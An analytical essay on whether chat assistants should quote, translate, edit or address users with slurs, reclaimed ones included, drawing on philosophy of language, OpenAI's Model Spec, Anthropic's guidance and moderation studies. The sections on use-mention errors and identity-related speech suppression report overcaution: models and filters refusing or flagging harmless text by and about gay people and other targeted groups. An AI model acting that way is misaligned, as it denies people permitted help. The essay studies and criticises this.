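Meta moderates slurs that people have already posted. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude also has to decide whether to write the slur. A user might ask where the f-word came from, or want a translation of a message that contains it. The gay man might paste in his post about the bar and ask for help with the punctuation. Or he might ask the assistant to call him the f-word, as his friends do.

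Only the last request asks the assistant to apply the slur to somebody. In the first two it would mention the word, and in the third it would work on a sentence the user wrote. An assistant that always refused to produce slurs would turn down the last request and do a poor job of the others.

### What the theories imply for each request

Philosophers developed their theories of slurs for human speakers, so applying them to an assistant takes some extrapolation. Under nearly all of them, an assistant may explain a slur's history, because this mentions the word without applying it to anyone. Prohibitionists would want the assistant to write "the f-word", since their ban covers mentions too. Stojnić and Lepore would expect the full spelling to upset some readers whatever the purpose. An explanation can be complete without spelling the word out, so neither view is a reason to refuse.

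The theories differ more over the other three requests:

| Theory | Quote or translate it | Edit a member's text | Address the user with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hom: protest | A quotation makes no claim | The protest is the writer's | Claims that he deserves contempt |
| Jeshion: new meaning | Find a word with the same sense | Keep the friendly sense | "Queer" is open to outsiders, the f-word isn't |
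| Camp, Nunberg, Bolinger: signals | The signal is the original speaker's | The signal is the writer's | Suggests contempt, unless his request explains the choice |
| Bianchi: echo | Keep any irony | Keep the cues to the irony | Works if he recognises the echo |
| Ritchie: "we" | The original speaker's "we" counts | The writer's "we" counts | Fails, because the assistant isn't one of "us" |
| Cepollaro: authoritativeness | Make clear whose words they are | The writer's reputation counts | Depends on his trust |
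| Anderson and Lepore: prohibition | Mask the word | Allowed if the assistant is only the writer's tool | Forbidden |
| Anderson: community of practice | Needs no special standing | The writer's circle counts | Needs standing that the assistant lacks |
| Stojnić and Lepore: articulation | A new word brings new associations | Keep the writer's spelling | Depends on what the word brings to his mind |
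| Antony: history of the word | Acceptable with a good reason | What readers know about the writer counts | What he knows about the assistant counts |
| Herbert: uptake | Readers must see that it's a quotation | Consider who will read it | Only he has to understand it |

Translating a slur is harder than quoting one because languages rarely have matching slurs. The Colombian architect in the MultiPRIDE data tweeted that he had woken up more of a "marica" than on any other day. In English, the f-slur might make him sound bitter, "queer" might make him sound political, and "gay" would lose the joke. An assistant could pick one and explain the problem in a sentence. But if someone needs the translation to judge how serious a threat is, softening the slur could be dangerous.

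If a Black songwriter asks an assistant to edit a lyric containing the "-a" form of the n-word, "correcting" the spelling to "-er" would turn a friendly word into a much more hostile one. The assistant might also standardise the rest of the lyric, since Mire and colleagues found that reward models score standard English higher.

### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's rules for how its models should behave by who can override them. The guideline against swearing is near the bottom, and a user can override it just by asking the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate. The ban on hateful content is at the top, or "root", level, so neither users nor developers can override it. Such content "includes slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes."

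The wording doesn't make clear whether the ban covers reclaimed slurs. The ban concerns hateful content that targets protected groups, so a friendly use of the f-slur might fall outside it, or the list might make every slur hateful by definition. OpenAI tells its models to assume the best intentions when a request is ambiguous, but also to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, which could lead them to refuse in doubtful cases.

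Discussing slurs is more clearly allowed. The assistant may refer to hateful content objectively in critical, analytical or educational contexts, provided it doesn't endorse it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful. The good answer quotes a line, labels it as antisemitic propaganda and criticises it, while the bad answer gives the same line without criticism.

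Under another rule, the assistant should translate, paraphrase or correct text that the user supplies, even if it would not be allowed to write that text itself. The rule covers "restricted or sensitive content", which seems to include slurs because the ban on hateful content is in the document's part on sensitive content. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so a corrected copy adds little risk. The assistant may not add disallowed material of its own. It could therefore fix the punctuation in the bar post for either the gay man or the straight man, but it couldn't safely add a second joke with the f-word.

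The rule against abuse is weaker than the ban on hateful content, and users can switch it off. When a user describes himself as a short, balding computer science professor and asks for a roast, the recommended answer makes fun of his height and hairline. A request like this can't override the ban on hateful content, so a gay professor who asked for a roast apparently couldn't get one that used the f-slur.

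OpenAI lets the model believe the professor's claim about who he is, but it is warier when a false claim could do harm. In another example, a user says he is a 41-year-old father and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may give general arguments but shouldn't tailor them to him, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The document also says the assistant should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That instruction comes from the rule on illicit behaviour, but if it were applied to slurs, the assistant couldn't ask "Are you gay?" before agreeing to edit a poem.

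OpenAI has since updated the document twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the ban on hateful content. The company says in the 2025 version that its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

In a published system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), Anthropic tells Claude that it "can discuss virtually any topic factually and objectively." That covers questions about where a slur came from, and probably quoting the slur in the answer. It doesn't settle whether Claude should use a slur in a poem or call a user the f-word at his request. *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's broader statement of principles, applies to the company's general-access models. Some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so they might respond differently to the same request.

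### Mistaking a mention for a use

An assistant can follow these rules only if it can tell when a text is mentioning hateful language rather than using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge a hateful or false claim and often repeat it. One such reply attributes the charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes. The researchers asked models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, and separately whether it was hate speech.

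| System | Mentions mistaken for use | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | Not tested | 20.0% | 36.7% |

GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5 at recognising mentions but slightly better at not flagging counterspeech, so a model can evidently misclassify a phrase and still judge the whole reply correctly. But the two errors are related. Across hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mentions it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of the others.

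Quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to flag replies to hate speech. It flagged 28.6% of the replies that contained them and 7.2% of those that didn't. But the percentages imply that the test had only 90 such replies, and that GPT-4 flagged 2 of the 7 with quotation marks and 6 of the 83 without. The misinformation results show the same pattern, with 25.0% against 9.8%. One explanation is that people tend to put the nastiest phrases in quotation marks to distance themselves from them.

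A longer prompt fixed most of the problem. It included definitions of use and mention, an explanation that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 flagged 1.6% of counterspeech, down from 8.9%, and still caught 77.6% of hate speech, down from 80.0%. This worked much better than adding an exception for reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's policy, probably because a text usually shows that it is quoting somebody but often doesn't show who wrote it.

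These models are old, although MiniMax still made similar mistakes in 2026. The models also had to pick one of two labels, while an assistant can quote a line and add an explanation. Hateful claims are also easier cases than slurs. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether it is acceptable even to mention certain slurs when a milder form is available. Chance and colleagues' annotators seem to have cared a great deal about who was quoting the n-word.

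### Filters around the assistant

A refusal may also come from a separate filter that checks the assistant's text before the user sees it. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) audited five services that can act as such filters, including Perspective, a version of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. The audit used seven datasets, two of them made from films and television shows, and covered only text that the services should have allowed.

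They measured how much each group's speech suffered by dividing two false positive rates:

suppression = rate for text about the group / rate for all text

If a filter wrongly flags 4% of all harmless text and 6% of harmless text about LGBT people (invented figures), the suppression is 6/4 = 1.5. A value above 1 means the filter wrongly flags harmless text about the group more often than harmless text overall.

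Suppression was above average for every group except straight people and Christians, seven of the nine in all, with some variation between services. The reasons for flagging followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag text about disabled people for self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. A filter could therefore flag a gay man's poem containing the f-slur because of the poem's subject rather than the slur.

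The audit is less direct evidence about reclaimed slurs, because it grouped texts by whom they were about rather than who wrote them, and it didn't measure slurs separately. The ratio can also look alarming even when mistakes are rare. For example, a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of all text and 0.2% of text about a group has a suppression of 2. The services made fewer such mistakes on the kind of text that generative systems handle than on short posts by users.

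The result may also depend on which company's system a user is using. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Model-Dependent Moderation* and found that the choice of system largely determined what counted as hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, their test sentences combined "all" or "some", a neutral term or slur for a group, and a hateful phrase. The systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education or class. This suggests that systems differ less on the best-known slurs, at least when the rest of the sentence is also hateful.

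### What if the user says he is gay?

None of these tests varied what users said about themselves and then checked whether the assistant helped them. Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, note that researchers know little about how moderation works for people who use real generative AI products. The nearest evidence comes from classification studies. Dorn and colleagues told models which group a post's author belonged to, and the conjoint experiments varied the author's race when testing GPT-4o, which ChatGPT stopped offering in February 2026. In both, the researchers supplied the identity as a fact about someone else, whereas a user might lie about his own identity to get the assistant's help.

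Researchers could easily test this directly by sending an assistant the four requests from a user who says he is gay, one who says he is straight, and one who doesn't mention his sexuality, for 12 combinations. They would record whether the assistant helped, kept the slur, or lectured the user. They would also need to include some plainly hostile requests, to see whether saying "I'm gay" was enough to get the assistant to comply.

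The three users shouldn't always get different treatment. An assistant should explain the f-word to any user, gay or not. Equal treatment might also be fine for editing, if the assistant kept to the user's own words. The user's claim about his identity matters most when he wants the assistant to write new text containing the slur or call him by it.

### Can an assistant reclaim a slur?

A straight copy editor at a gay magazine can correct a column full of f-slurs without calling anyone by the slur. The columnist is using the word, and readers judge it by who he is. An assistant that fixes the punctuation in the bar post is in the same position. It doesn't belong to any group that a slur targets, but it doesn't need to, because the gay man is telling the joke.

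The comparison is weaker if the assistant writes new lines for him. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that platforms should moderate harmful content by the same rules whether or not someone used AI to make it. It also discusses Fisher's opposing view that text a user generates with a language model isn't the user's own speech. Applying the same rules seems right for slurs. If the gay man reads a new verse, likes it and posts it under his name, his readers will take it as coming from him, and they would take the same verse as coming from a straight man if a straight man posted it. The assistant's draft is much like the sentence about the bar before anyone has posted it.

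When the assistant addresses the user, the assistant is the only possible speaker. Bianchi's echo theory might still allow a reclaimed use here. An echo depends on the listener recognising the mockery, and someone who asked to be called the f-word is unlikely to mistake the reply for sincere contempt. But a speaker who echoes an insult must also reject it, and it is far from clear that a language model has the attitudes needed to do that. The user could avoid this problem by treating the reply as a performance, like an actor's line.

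Even a successful echo wouldn't reclaim the word. In Jusińska's account, the new convention starts when members of the group use the echo to identify themselves. An assistant can't sincerely identify itself as gay, so at most it can repeat a joke that gay men have already adopted.

Prohibitionism gives a firmer answer on whether the assistant may call the gay user the f-word. The ban exempts members of the group, and the assistant isn't one, so it may not do this even if he wants it to. The theory is less clear about editing his post. If the ban covers every occurrence of the word, the assistant breaks it by returning the corrected post. If the assistant is only a tool, like a spellchecker, the user is still the one writing the word, and he is exempt. A prohibitionist could say that the assistant stops being a tool when it starts talking to the user, which a spellchecker doesn't do.

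Bianchi's theory better explains why a gay user might enjoy the reply. But the number of users gives developers a reason to follow the prohibitionist rule anyway. A straight bartender who jokes with his regulars hardly affects who uses the f-word. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could make the friendly use familiar to many people who have never heard it from a gay friend, and some would copy it. This is a problem for the f-word, whose insular reclamation depends on outsiders not using it, but not for "queer".

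The user also loses more when an assistant refuses to edit his poem than when it declines to call him the f-word. His friends can call him that, and are better placed to, but he can't so easily get editing help elsewhere.

### Refusing everyone or trusting the user

Suppose that 100 users say they belong to the targeted group and ask for help with a text that contains the slur. Let *t* be the share who will use the text in a reclaimed way, *b* the benefit of helping one of them, and *h* the harm of helping one of the others. Helping all of them is better than refusing all of them if:

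*t* × *b* > (1 − *t*) × *h*

If *t* is 0.8, helping is better unless the harm from helping someone without a good reason is more than four times the benefit of helping someone with one (0.8/0.2). Out of every 100 people who ask, a blanket refusal would turn away 80 with a good reason to hinder the other 20.

How much a refusal hinders those 20 depends on what they want. A bigot who asks for better punctuation has already written his insult and can post it unedited, so *h* is small. It would be much larger if he wanted 50 new messages to send to a gay classmate. In OpenAI's example, a user wants new ideas for taunting a boy at school for being gay, and the assistant should decline. It should still decline if the user adds that he is gay himself.

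Users would be even more tempted to make false claims here than to put misleading rainbow flags in their public profiles, because nobody they know would see the claims. If *t* fell to 0.2, helping would be better only if the harm was less than a quarter of the benefit. Proofreading might still meet that condition, but writing new jokes with the slur might not. An assistant that relied on the claim would then have to start refusing honest users too.

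Refusals fall mostly on the people the slur targets, and the formula doesn't count that harm separately. A gay man who gets a lecture instead of an edited poem learns that the assistant treats his name for himself as hate speech. Quietly replacing the f-slur with "gay" could be worse, since he might not notice until after he published the poem. If an assistant won't reproduce the word, it should tell him so, mark the place and edit everything else.

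Relying on users' claims about their identity would also pressure people who aren't out to disclose it, as it would on a social media platform. An assistant that edits people's own words without asking who they are avoids this, and doesn't have to judge whether they are telling the truth.

Even when a user does belong to the group a slur targets, that sometimes shouldn't decide whether the assistant uses it. A gay man might write, "Call me the f-word. It's what I am, and I deserve it." He belongs to the group, but he is using the word with contempt for himself. The assistant shouldn't call him the f-word, and it should respond to how badly he seems to feel.
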